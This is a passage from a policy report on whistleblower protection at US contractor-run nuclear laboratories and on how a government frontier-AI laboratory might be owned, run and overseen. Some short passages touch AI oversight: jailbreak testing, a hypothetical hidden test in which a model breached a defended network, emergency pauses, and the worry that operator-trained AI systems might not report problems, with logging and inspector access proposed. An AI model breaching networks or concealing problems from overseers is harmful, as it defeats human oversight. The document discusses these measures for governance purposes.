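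Contractors also interpret their results favorably. The company building Hanford's waste treatment plant was pleased when 63% to 74% of its staff said they could raise concerns without fear. When the department's independent reviewers asked a similar question at the same plant, the results were slightly better, at 72% to 80%, but the reviewers concluded that the matter needed attention.

GAO found that in 20 years the department had issued only two formal violation notices for retaliation, in 2005 and 2008, and one warning letter. In 2013 the department decided that it had no authority to treat retaliation over nuclear safety concerns as a safety violation, though it had already done so twice. Its enforcement office knew of only three cases that contractors themselves had reported. All three came from Savannah River, and at least two began with concerns that employees had taken to the same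 manager, whose job was to handle such concerns. Her employer fired her in 2015, and she alleged that this was partly because she had cooperated with GAO.

Retaliation can also affect employees who aren't its target, because those who see a colleague punished may stop reporting anything. At one site, a contractor used a freedom of information request to get records of an employee's contacts with the Energy Department, then warned staff at a general meeting not to take concerns to the department. The number of concerns its employees raised then dropped sharply. At commercial reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission watches for signs that employees are afraid to report problems, and can send the company a public letter even when nobody has proved retaliation. GAO found that the Energy Department generally passed concerns like these back to the contractor.

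### Who pays the lawyers

An operator can usually fight a complaint with government money, because the department generally reimburses an employer's reasonable legal costs, in most cases provisionally while the case is going on. The employee may have to pay for a lawyer themselves or give up a share of any award. In a random sample of 30 of the case files, 22 employees seemed to have no lawyer, while lawyers submitted 26 of the employers' 30 responses.

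The law generally bars reimbursement of legal fees that an employer incurs after losing on the merits. The department can reimburse settlements, which gives an operator with a weak case a good reason to settle. The federal contractor law is stricter and allows reimbursement of a settlement only if the employee had very little chance of winning.

The department is supposed to review these settlements but often has not. Its Inspector General found that it had reimbursed three, worth more than $1.8 million in total, without evidence of a proper review. POGO's *Why is DOE Still Funding Fights against Whistleblowers?* reports that Senator Edward Markey asked the Energy Secretary why 78% of the settlement agreements had not been formally reviewed. In August 2016, the department's *AL 2016-06* (2016) gave contracting officers guidance on when to pay.

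### What has changed since

GAO made six recommendations and now counts four as carried out. The most useful change took effect in January 2017, when the department amended its rules to make clear that it can fine a contractor for retaliating against employees who raise nuclear safety concerns. Its enforcement office must also check Labor Department complaints and court rulings every quarter for cases it may have missed.

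The other two changes are less impressive. A 2019 order sets rules for when the department can pass an employee's concern back to the contractor. The department's reviewers now check that the contractor's employee concerns office is independent, but the department still does not dictate where in the company that office sits. A 2018 policy on workplaces where people are afraid to speak up relies mostly on powers the department already had.

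A fifth recommendation, for independent checks on whether employees feel able to report problems, is still partly complete. GAO closed the sixth recommendation unfulfilled because the department never fully evaluated the federal contractor law's pilot. GAO said the pilot had expired, which is misleading because Congress had made the law permanent.

The department has also published a *Part 708 Pro Se Guide* for employees without a lawyer, which includes a sample complaint. The guide should help them with the paperwork, but they may still face a company's legal team alone.

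Hanford Challenge (2016), a group that supports workers at the Hanford site, doubted that the department would reform itself. It asked Congress to allow punitive damages and direct access to jury trials. The federal contractor law now partly provides for the second. Either side can ask for a jury once a case reaches court, but the employee must first give the agency a chance to decide.

### Two investigators and two engineers

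In 2002, Los Alamos hired two former police chiefs, Glenn Walp and Steven Doran, to investigate theft and other wrongdoing. They found that employees had been buying goods for themselves with laboratory money, and complained that managers were obstructing their investigation. The laboratory fired both men that November, while federal investigators were looking into the same problems. The Energy Department's Inspector General called the decision incomprehensible.

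Soon after the scandal became public, the laboratory's director resigned, and in January 2003 the University of California rehired both men as consultants. Walp later settled with the university for $930,000. In April 2003 the Energy Secretary announced that the university would, for the first time, have to compete for the contract to run Los Alamos. The two men did better than most employees who report problems, but more because of newspapers and Congress than because of the formal procedures.

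Walter Tamosaitis was a senior engineer for URS at Hanford's waste treatment plant, a construction project rather than a laboratory. In 2010 he warned that the plant might not mix radioactive waste safely, and URS soon removed him from the project. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board investigated and reported in 2011 that the plant had a "failed safety culture".

Tamosaitis complained to the Labor Department under the nuclear safety law, waited the required year and went to federal court. He lost at first, and URS laid him off in 2013. An appeals court revived his case in 2014 and held that he had a right to a jury. In August 2015, before any trial, he settled for $4.1 million, and the company admitted no wrongdoing. The process took five years, and few employees could count on a settlement that large.

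Donna Busche, who managed nuclear safety for URS at the same plant, also said that the company had retaliated against her for raising concerns. URS fired her in February 2014. The Energy Secretary's office asked the Inspector General to find out why, but two contractors withheld several thousand emails and other documents, mostly on the ground that their communications with lawyers were confidential. GAO points out that both contracts required the companies to hand over such documents. Department officials thought a subpoena would probably fail, and the inquiry ended in October 2014 without a conclusion.

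Her case is the more worrying of the two for anyone designing a new laboratory. The government's investigator could not get the documents, even though the government had a contractual right to them and a cabinet secretary's office wanted the answer.

### Losing a clearance

An employee of a weapons laboratory who loses a security clearance may have no work left to do there, and the loss can end a career because other employers in the field often require a clearance too. The government decides who keeps a clearance, but the operator can prompt a review by reporting an employee to security officials. The three sets of rules mainly cover punishment by the employer. A judge who orders an operator to reinstate someone cannot order the government to give them a clearance.

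Courts rarely help either. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy had denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine repair facility, because of his criminal convictions and past drinking, then dismissed him because his job required one. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears civil servants' appeals could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether it was right to deny the clearance. The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that the executive branch should judge who might betray secrets.

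Lower courts have generally applied *Egan* to retaliation claims too. In a discrimination case, one appeals court allowed a narrow exception for claims that colleagues knowingly gave security officials false information. Congress has barred agencies from revoking a clearance to punish a lawful disclosure, and in 2018 it extended this protection to contractors' employees. But they have to bring their complaints within the executive branch, because the law does not let them sue over the merits of the decision.

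Losing a clearance would probably hurt an AI researcher less than it would a warhead designer, since most AI jobs do not require one. But the researcher would still lose access to the laboratory and any chance of finding out whether anyone had fixed the reported problem.

### A withheld test result at an AI laboratory

Suppose a company runs an AI laboratory for the government, and an engineer there learns that her managers left a test result out of a report to the sponsoring agency. In the test, a model broke into a well-defended computer network. She tells the federal official who oversees the contract, and the company fires her. The rules that protect her depend mostly on which agency sponsors the laboratory.

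| Sponsor | Part 708 | Federal contractor law | Nuclear safety law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Yes, if the work relates to a site it owns or leases | Yes | Probably not |
| Commerce Department | No | Yes | No |
| Intelligence agency | No | No | No |

An engineer at an Energy Department laboratory who reported that a cybersecurity test had been hidden could choose between Part 708 and the federal contractor law. She would usually do better with the contractor law because it has a longer deadline and can lead to a jury trial. The nuclear safety law would probably not apply, even at Los Alamos, where the operator has the nuclear indemnity, because hiding a cybersecurity test does not violate either nuclear statute. It might apply if the model had revealed secret bomb designs, which the Atomic Energy Act protects. An engineer who reported a leak of nuclear secrets could therefore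 have more protection than one who reported an equally dangerous model with no nuclear connection.

If the laboratory were under the Commerce Department, an employee would be protected only by the federal contractor whistleblower law and would complain to the department's inspector general. She would have even less protection under an intelligence agency, because that law excludes reports about an intelligence agency's activities and anything an employee discovers while working on a contract for one. A separate law bars retaliation against intelligence contractors' employees who report through approved channels, such as an inspector general or the intelligence committees in Congress, but it leaves enforcement to the executive branch and gives employees no right to sue.

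Even with a friendly sponsor, her report of the hidden test would have to fit one of the protected categories. If a law or regulation required the company to report all its results, she could easily say the company had broken it. If only the contract required it, the company could argue that it had only breached an agreement. She could instead call the model a "substantial and specific danger", but judges who apply those words to civil servants' complaints ask how likely the harm is and how soon it might come. Nobody may know that about a new model. She might do best to call the omission gross mismanagement of the contract.

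Congress or the sponsoring agency could remove most of this doubt by making it a legal duty to report dangerous test results. The engineer would still need to be careful about whom she told, because none of these rules gives her a right to reveal classified information. Part 708 excludes a complaint if the employee improperly disclosed secrets while making the report.

### Employees of private AI companies

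Employees of private AI companies have less protection in some ways. No federal law deals specifically with reports about dangerous AI. The federal contractor law covers companies that sell to civilian agencies, and its wording does not clearly require a reported public danger to be related to the contract, so some AI companies' staff may already be able to use it. Otherwise, they depend mainly on state law and on federal laws about particular subjects, such as securities fraud.

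California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, but a company can build a dangerous model without breaking the law. The state's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects certain employees of frontier AI developers who have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. They can report their concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

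SB 53's special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw a hidden test result might not qualify. The law also counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Both limits make it narrower than the federal contractor law. But an employee who uses it usually has no security clearance to lose, and can complain to a state official who did not hire the company.

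In May 2025 senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee. According to Policy Soup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, it would protect employees and independent contractors who report AI security weaknesses or violations internally or to regulators, the Justice Department or Congress. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on 3 August, did not list it among enacted laws.

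In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) think the bill of that name already does most of what a strong law should. But they warn that it could leave out some of the people best placed to notice a problem, including outside evaluators whom companies hire to test frontier models, and employees who report violations of state AI laws. Protecting outside evaluators would matter particularly if the government paid one laboratory to check another's models, because the person who found a dangerous result might not work for the company that built the model.

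## Proposals to bring frontier AI into this arrangement

People who want a government laboratory for frontier AI disagree about what it should do. Some want it to test companies' models, others want it to provide secure computers, and a few want it to build the most capable models itself. A testing laboratory would leave the AI industry much as it is, but a laboratory that built frontier models would have to compete with the industry or absorb part of it. The best-known proposals for a national project to build such models are the vaguest about who would own and run it.

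### Testing other people's models

The most detailed plan comes from the Federation of American Scientists, which wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a National AI Laboratory as an FFRDC. A nonprofit or university would probably run it. Its staff would:

- develop better ways of measuring what models can do, and help turn them into technical standards,
- look for security weaknesses, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules),
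- test whether models reveal dangerous information, for example about biological weapons,
- advise on which models and chips might need export controls.

They would not build frontier models. The Federation points out that training one from scratch can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while experiments on existing models need only millions of dollars' worth of computing a year. The plan includes no power to make companies hand over unreleased models, so the laboratory would depend on their cooperation.

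The Federation describes two possible versions, a prototype and a full laboratory. The prototype, called the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge, would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation gives no budget for the full laboratory but compares it to the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC with about 700 staff and an annual budget of $130 million.

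Pay is a central reason for using a contractor. According to the Federation, people who join AI companies straight from a PhD often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. A contractor could pay more than the civil service, though probably not as much as AI companies do. The Federation hopes that freedom to publish would partly make up for the lower pay, since many industry researchers have sought university posts at far lower salaries.

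The pay argument also applies to the office that would oversee the laboratory. Procurement rules let an agency create an FFRDC only if the government has enough expertise to judge the work. The Federation would give that job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's existing AI testing office. But that office hires under the same federal rules that, in the Federation's view, make it hard to recruit top researchers. It could therefore lack the expertise to judge the laboratory's work, even if the laboratory itself recruits excellent staff.

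Commerce would also have to show that no existing organisation could do the work. The Federation argues that the Software Engineering Institute concentrates on defence, and that laboratories such as Los Alamos mainly use AI to speed up science. The second point is harder to argue now that Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* seeks investment for, among other things, evaluating AI's reliability, safety and security.

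The Federation estimates that setting up an FFRDC takes 12 to 18 months from the first public notice to full operation. This may be optimistic, because in one of its two examples, a cybersecurity center that Commerce already sponsors, the department took 17 months just to award the contract. The agency must publish at least three notices over 90 days, and the White House's procurement office must review the plan.

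A National AI Laboratory might not be fully GOCO. The Federation does not specify that the government would own the site, and the laboratory could buy its computers or rent them from a cloud company.

### Providing secure computers

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes the Department of Energy's laboratories as natural starting points for government partnerships on secure AI development. It argues that the computers and security systems the labs use for science could, with suitable protection, be expanded to support frontier AI. In one version, the government would provide secure infrastructure and counterintelligence while companies did the research, under contracts that might last more than 20 years.

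The division of work resembles that of a GOCO laboratory, but the companies would have more power than Triad has. The companies and the government would decide together how to govern the partnership, and the government might offer the companies regulatory relief or protection for their intellectual property.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies pool money with private companies to build shared infrastructure for frontier AI. This infrastructure could supplement or replace national supercomputing projects. The arrangement would not fit easily with the Department of Energy's contract, which assumes that a single government is in charge.

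### Building the most capable models

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did much to popularise the idea of a national AI project with a June 2024 essay. He argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might arrive before the end of the decade. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) summarises his forecast that security officials, once they understood the stakes, would consider options ranging from locking down the AI companies to nationalising the research outright. Nationalisation would go further than a GOCO contract.

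In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of intellectual work. The phrase does not specify who would own the project or employ its staff. It could mean a GOCO laboratory, since contractors ran Los Alamos and the wartime bomb plants, but people often invoke the Manhattan Project just to suggest urgency and a large budget.

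Harris and Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists about how a national superintelligence project could work. They concluded that if one department oversaw the project, it would probably have to be the Department of Energy, because of its experience with supercomputers, infrastructure, security and nonproliferation. Most of the energy and security specialists they asked, including some government officials, doubted that the government could run the project well day to day.

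Harris and Harris would limit the government's role to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, control of the AI, and the chain of command. The AI companies would supply the technical expertise through a public-private partnership. Private investors would earn returns from any models the project could safely sell, whereas Triad's owners earn only a fee. The government would pay for security, control and oversight.

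One option Harris and Harris suggest in a footnote is for the Department of Energy to sponsor a group of FFRDCs to oversee the project, which is a different job from running a laboratory. They consider government clearances too slow and would accept private background checks instead, giving up one of the main protections at the weapons laboratories.

Much of their evidence is hard to check because it comes from anonymous interviews and they have blacked out parts of the text. This includes the evidence for their most alarming claim, that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. Their conclusion about daily management is easier to believe because it matches the government's reasons for hiring contractors since 1943.

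*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project under direct government control, without arguing for or against one. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to approve or reject important steps, such as training a new model; the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has no comparable power. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests relaxing the "substantial and specific danger" test in whistleblower law, so that employees would need only a reasonable belief that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

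The Alexander Hamilton Society's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, a 2026 essay by the student Benson Pham, cites government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) plants as one way the United States paid for wartime production. For AI, however, Pham proposes a federally chartered consortium with a board on which companies hold a majority. He models it partly on SEMATECH, which was funded half by 14 American chipmakers and half by the Defense Department. The consortium would arrange energy and computing, pay for shared research on safety and testing, and expire unless Congress renewed it every five years. It could not develop its own AGI products.

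Los Alamos comes closest to proposing a GOCO laboratory that builds advanced AI. It wants money to build what it calls "frontier-class AI models for defense and research" using its experimental data, including unique data from weapons tests. Triad's existing contract would presumably cover the work. But a model trained on weapons data might be excellent at physics and still fall well short of the best general-purpose models. The laboratory also has an obvious interest in a larger budget.

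| Proposal | Main work | Owner | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Laboratory | Testing models | Not specified | A contractor, probably a nonprofit or university |
| Gladstone AI's national project | Building superintelligence | A public-private partnership, with details left open | AI companies, under federal supervision |
| Project under direct federal control | Building AGI | The government | The government |
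| National AGI Consortium | Infrastructure and shared research | Not specified | A board with a private majority |
| Los Alamos initiative | Building and evaluating models | The government | Triad |

### What already exists

The laboratories already work with most of the leading AI companies as partners and customers. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that Livermore and Sandia would share. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the work would include nuclear security, with selective review of proposed uses and advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. OpenAI had already worked with Los Alamos to assess whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. Los Alamos expected to gain more from the models once staff could use them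 on a classified system.

The largest programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The executive order that created it compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but the mission's work has so far been much more open and varied.

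In December 2025, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, signed memorandums of understanding to collaborate on the mission, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). By June 2026 the department listed more than 60 partners, but Anthropic was no longer among them. The department gave no reason on the list, though by then Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon.

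In a December 2025 notice, the department also announced a consortium with private organisations to prepare the laboratories' scientific data and develop "self-improving" AI models for science and engineering (summarised in PolicyRisk, 2025). Government, university and company researchers would be able to use the models.

Federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission in July 2026 and chose 278 projects from over 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Los Alamos and Sandia together lead 13 projects (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*). In October the Department of Energy awarded another $159 million to 12 projects, bringing the first year's total to 297 (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*).

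The department now calls the AI in these projects "Super Intelligence," which makes the projects sound more like a national superintelligence project than they are. One of the October awards went to a company that will simulate a fusion device, and another went to Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, to design microchips that can survive radiation and extreme cold. In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Darío Gil, the official in charge of Genesis, rejected reports that his office was diverting money from other research to the program.

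None of these arrangements turns a frontier developer into a national laboratory. The companies keep their own staff, data centers and commercial models, and the Department of Energy does not set their missions. OpenAI seems satisfied with this division. Its *Advancing the next era of national science* proposes that the government coordinate priorities and invest in shared infrastructure, laboratories and universities define the problems, and industry contribute frontier AI.

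### The case against central control

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer objects to "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns AI outright, and to "soft" nationalisation, in which it takes shares or a cut of the profits. He argues that competition reveals which ideas work, and that officials with a stake in the industry would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support. He would rather deal with AI's problems through taxes or regulations that apply to everyone.

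This is a good argument against a single national project that replaces private developers, because the whole country would depend on one organisation's technical choices. It is much weaker against a laboratory that tests models, or one that builds them alongside private companies. The United States has run national laboratories for decades without closing private research in the same fields.

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) propose a large government programme modelled on the Apollo Moon programme. They calculate that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of US GDP, which would be about $100 billion a year today. They object to secrecy and military control, although Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer and is hardly hostile to military AI.

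- **Trust.** People may refuse to use a technology that they associate with secret weapons work. Chessen and Martell blame that association for much of the public's fear of nuclear power.
- **Power.** A secret, centralised project would put AGI in the hands of a few people.
- **Competition with China.** A race to build power plants and data centers would favour China, which is very good at projects of that kind.

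One proposed programme is based on the view that AI will matter less as a single "wonder weapon" than as a technology used throughout the economy. It would therefore pay for education, civilian uses, energy and a wider range of research, as well as safety testing and protection against theft.

An agency could use the same kind of contract for an open civilian programme or a secret military one, so a preference for either is not an argument against contractors. NASA, which ran Apollo, has a contractor-run laboratory, and many of the Department of Energy's contractor-run laboratories do open science. Openness and security conflict over model weights, however, because a programme cannot both publish its best model and protect it from theft.

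### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made ownership a practical question. Anthropic's contract with the department barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days.

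On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to agree. Otherwise, he threatened, he would use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the strength of the government's case would depend on what it demanded:

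| Demand | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Serve the government before other customers | Well established |
| Supply Claude without the contract's restrictions | Disputed, perhaps leaning towards the government |
| Retrain Claude to remove its safeguards | Harder for the government to defend |

The dispute over the restrictions depends on what counts as the product. The government could argue that it wanted the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of what it sold, and that the Act does not clearly let the government order a product a company does not make. A retrained model would look even more like a new product, and forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if training choices count as expression. Rozenshtein adds that Hegseth did not need to win in court, because a believable threat might be enough.

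The Defense Department also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which is hard to reconcile with a threat to compel access to its technology. The department used two separate legal designations, and the courts have split over them. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled in August that one was "unlawful retaliation". In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026) reports that this ruling supports limits on the military's use of Claude, and on defence contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. Anthropic was considering a further challenge.

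If the government had owned Claude, it could have used the model without Anthropic's permission, even if a contractor's staff had built it. Whether that is an advantage depends on how much one trusts the government. Anthropic's refusal limited surveillance and autonomous weapons, but voters had no say in the company's decision. Rozenshtein would prefer Congress to set the rules for military AI. Such rules could bind the Pentagon whether it owned a model or bought access to one.

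Owning the computers would not be enough to prevent a similar dispute. Venado is in a government-owned laboratory, but OpenAI owns the model it agreed to put on the machine. The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about the terms attached to a model, and a national laboratory that licensed its models from companies could have the same dispute.

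## How far frontier AI fits the arrangement

### Computers, power and weights

To own a frontier model outright, the government would need the computers and people that produce one, and private companies have nearly all of both. At Los Alamos, by contrast, the government paid for almost everything on the site. The laboratory now covers almost 40 square miles of federal land, and replacing its plant would cost about $39.1 billion. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have together made over $2 trillion in capital investments over their lifetimes, as Fitzgerald calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Synergy Research Group estimates that the largest cloud companies hold 48% of the world's data center capacity, according to a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, *超大規模雲端商拚AI基建 2026年資本支出估破6000億美元* (2026).

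The government could build its own data centers, lease them, buy them or take them. Building gives it the clearest ownership but may be slow. Electricity is now the main shortage, as 商傳媒 reports, so the laboratories' large sites are less useful than they look. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) of the research group Epoch AI note that power plants above three gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build, though they expect government backing to speed up construction.

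Leasing a data center would be faster. A management and operating contract requires a site that the government owns or controls, and a long lease of the whole building might count as control. But the landlord would get the building back when the lease ended, so the government would be in a weaker position than it is at Los Alamos.

The government could also buy a company's computers and weights, or take them and pay compensation. But weights lose value quickly. A former engineer at a frontier AI company, who writes as jhallard, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a model obtained this way would fall behind the best commercial models within about three months. To keep up, the government would need the people who could train the next model.

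jhallard imagines what might happen if the government forced an unwilling company to cooperate. The company retrains its model as ordered, but a few senior safety researchers resign and their teams have to reorganise. Investors start to worry about political interference, so the company struggles to raise money for computers it has already promised to buy. The government rescues it in return for board seats and more classified work, and the new clearance rules divide the staff. Customers leave. The government ends up in control of a company that is no longer at the frontier.

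This is only a thought experiment, and it assumes that rival companies stay free to hire whoever leaves. In a war, the government might restrict all the companies at once. DuPont was also reluctant, but it built Hanford anyway. The scenario is still a good reason to prefer willing operators, because AI researchers can change employers much more easily than DuPont could have moved a plutonium plant.

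### Laboratory budgets and company spending

The four companies expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital investments in 2026 and spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, according to Fitzgerald. Adding a fifth company brings the year's total to as much as $828 billion, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026). The last column below shows how long the four companies would take to spend each amount at their third-quarter rate.

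| Budget | Amount | Time for four companies to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| Seven AI supercomputers, 2027 request | $1.2bn | About 13 hours |
| Livermore, 2027 request | $3.2bn | 1.4 days |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | $5.3bn | 2.3 days |
| Sandia, 2025 | $5.8bn | 2.5 days |
| NNSA, 2026 | $25.4bn | 11 days |
| Department of Energy, 2027 request | $53.9bn | 24 days |
| Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP | $122bn | 53 days |
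| Apollo's peak share of GDP | $244bn | 107 days |

The American Nuclear Society's *Proposed FY 2027 DOE, NRC budgets ask for less* gives the figures for the whole department and for the supercomputers that would go to Argonne and Oak Ridge. The last two rows come from Berg and Ho. The other figures come from Tri-Valley CAREs' *Huge Increase for “Modernizing” Nuclear Weapons Production; Science Budget Slashed*, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory economic impact FY 2025* (2026), Sandia National Laboratories' *Facts & Figures* (2026) and NNSA's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The comparison is rough because the companies' investments also pay for things other than AI, while a laboratory's budget includes salaries and running costs.

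Berg and Ho, writing in July 2025, put Apollo's share of GDP at 0.8%, double Chessen and Martell's figure, because they count NASA's whole budget in Apollo's peak year. They calculated that a project on roughly this scale could train a model with about 2×10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. It would use the equivalent of 27 million H100s, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and 7.4 gigawatts of power, compared with one gigawatt for the data center proposed for Los Alamos.

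Private spending has since overtaken this benchmark. The four companies' planned investments for 2026 are about three times the Apollo figure and six times the Manhattan Project figure, so even a very generous Congress would probably not outspend the industry. A national project could still get ahead by pooling companies' existing computers, as Berg and Ho assume it would. They estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year. But the government would have to persuade or force several rivals to give up their most valuable equipment.

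### Pay, equity and the power to leave

An operator can pay its staff more than the civil service does, but it usually has no shares to offer. Los Alamos National Laboratory paid about $2 billion in salaries in the surrounding counties in fiscal 2025. Divided among Triad's roughly 13,200 employees, that is about $150,000 each, though the average includes students and excludes pay to people who live elsewhere. Meta has offered top AI researchers packages worth tens of millions of dollars, according to jhallard.

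Triad's staff therefore cannot get rich from the laboratory's success. If an AI company ran a government laboratory, it could pay staff in its own shares, but those staff would gain when the company did well, even if the laboratory did not. The agency could pay for large cash bonuses instead, but bonuses for finishing models on time would repeat a risk that Los Alamos took with its bonuses for plutonium work.

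The Federation of American Scientists points out that top researchers may own equity in private companies, which makes it harder for the government to employ them. A contractor that tests models would have the same difficulty, because a researcher with OpenAI shares should not judge OpenAI's models or those of its competitors. The contract could require staff to sell such shares or stay out of the relevant tests, but some good candidates would refuse these terms.

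Money may matter less to the best researchers than these figures suggest. jhallard writes that a surprising number of them are already worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and care more about the mission and interesting problems. OpenAI attracted strong researchers as a nonprofit, when it could offer them little financial gain. A government laboratory might recruit the same way if researchers believed in its mission.

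People with so many job options can also restrain their managers by leaving. Anthropic began when senior OpenAI employees left over disagreements about safety. At Los Alamos, the loss of nearly all the criticality specialists contributed to the 2013 pause. Those departures were a slow and expensive way to stop unsafe work, but managers eventually had to respond.

This check will weaken as AI does more of the research. jhallard describes how better coding models already help engineers build the next model faster. If models did most of the work, managers could lose a whole team and carry on, and fewer people would be able to notice a missing test result. AI systems might report problems themselves, but the operator would have trained them. The agency should therefore require the operator to keep complete records of what its AI systems do and give federal inspectors direct access to those records.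 It could also require several named people to approve each major training run.

More automation could make it easier for the government to replace an operator, provided the government owned the models that did the research. The models would stay with the laboratory when the operator changed, as most of the staff at Los Alamos do. But if the operator had brought in its own commercial models under licence, the laboratory might lose the models that did most of its work when that operator left.

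### One customer or a billion

The government is the only customer for warheads. Nuclear weapons account for 86% of the roughly $7 billion requested for Los Alamos in fiscal 2027, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Los Alamos National Laboratory FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request*. More than a billion people use AI models, so a national laboratory that built one would have to decide whether to serve those people or only the government.

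A laboratory that served only the government could keep secrets more easily, but its AI models might fall behind. Companies learn from how customers use their products and apply those lessons when training the next model. jhallard considers this one of the main ways leading companies stay ahead. Without customers' payments, the laboratory would also depend on Congress for all its money.

If the laboratory did serve the public, the agency would need to decide who could sell the model. Letting the operator own and license it, as Triad can with some inventions, would give one company a product taxpayers had paid for. The agency could instead license the model to several companies on equal terms, though they would probably complain about a publicly funded competitor.

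Selling access to a model is much safer than publishing its weights. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that little can stop an openly released model from spreading, and that further training can cheaply remove its safeguards. Countries trying to build nuclear bombs, by contrast, have to move reactors, fuel and centrifuges, which intelligence agencies can often detect.

Liability would be harder to arrange than it is for nuclear accidents. The existing indemnity would not cover an attack on a hospital's computers carried out with a model's help. An operator earning a fee of about 1% could hardly pay for a major disaster, so it would probably ask the agency for a similar indemnity. Covering everything would be a mistake, because the operator would then have less reason to be careful with a product that the public uses every day. The agency could leave the operator responsible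 for smaller claims and exclude wilful misconduct, which the nuclear indemnity covers.

The government can also influence a release without owning the model. *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI* (Wright, 2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and that OpenAI let the administration largely control who could use it first. This weakens the argument that the government must own a model to control its release. An informal request is much weaker than a written rule, but Congress could write a rule for private companies too.

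### Who could run it

| Operator | Skill at building frontier models | Conflicts of interest | How easily the government could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing AI company | High | Severe, because it sells competing models | Hard, because staff could return to the parent company |
| University | Strong in research, but not at this scale | Fairly small, apart from industry grants and spin-off companies | Fairly easy |
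| Nonprofit | Would have to hire it | Small if it takes no money from AI companies | Fairly easy |
| Consortium of AI companies | High | Severe, and members may also disagree | Very hard, because few skilled bidders would remain |

An existing AI company would be a poor fit to operate a government laboratory that builds models, because the procurement rules reserve management and operating contracts for work that is largely separate from the contractor's other business. Honeywell can run Sandia because it does not sell warheads commercially. If OpenAI or Google ran a government laboratory for frontier models, its main business would be almost the same as the laboratory's work. A separate subsidiary would help, but the parent company would still gain from anything its people learned at the laboratory.

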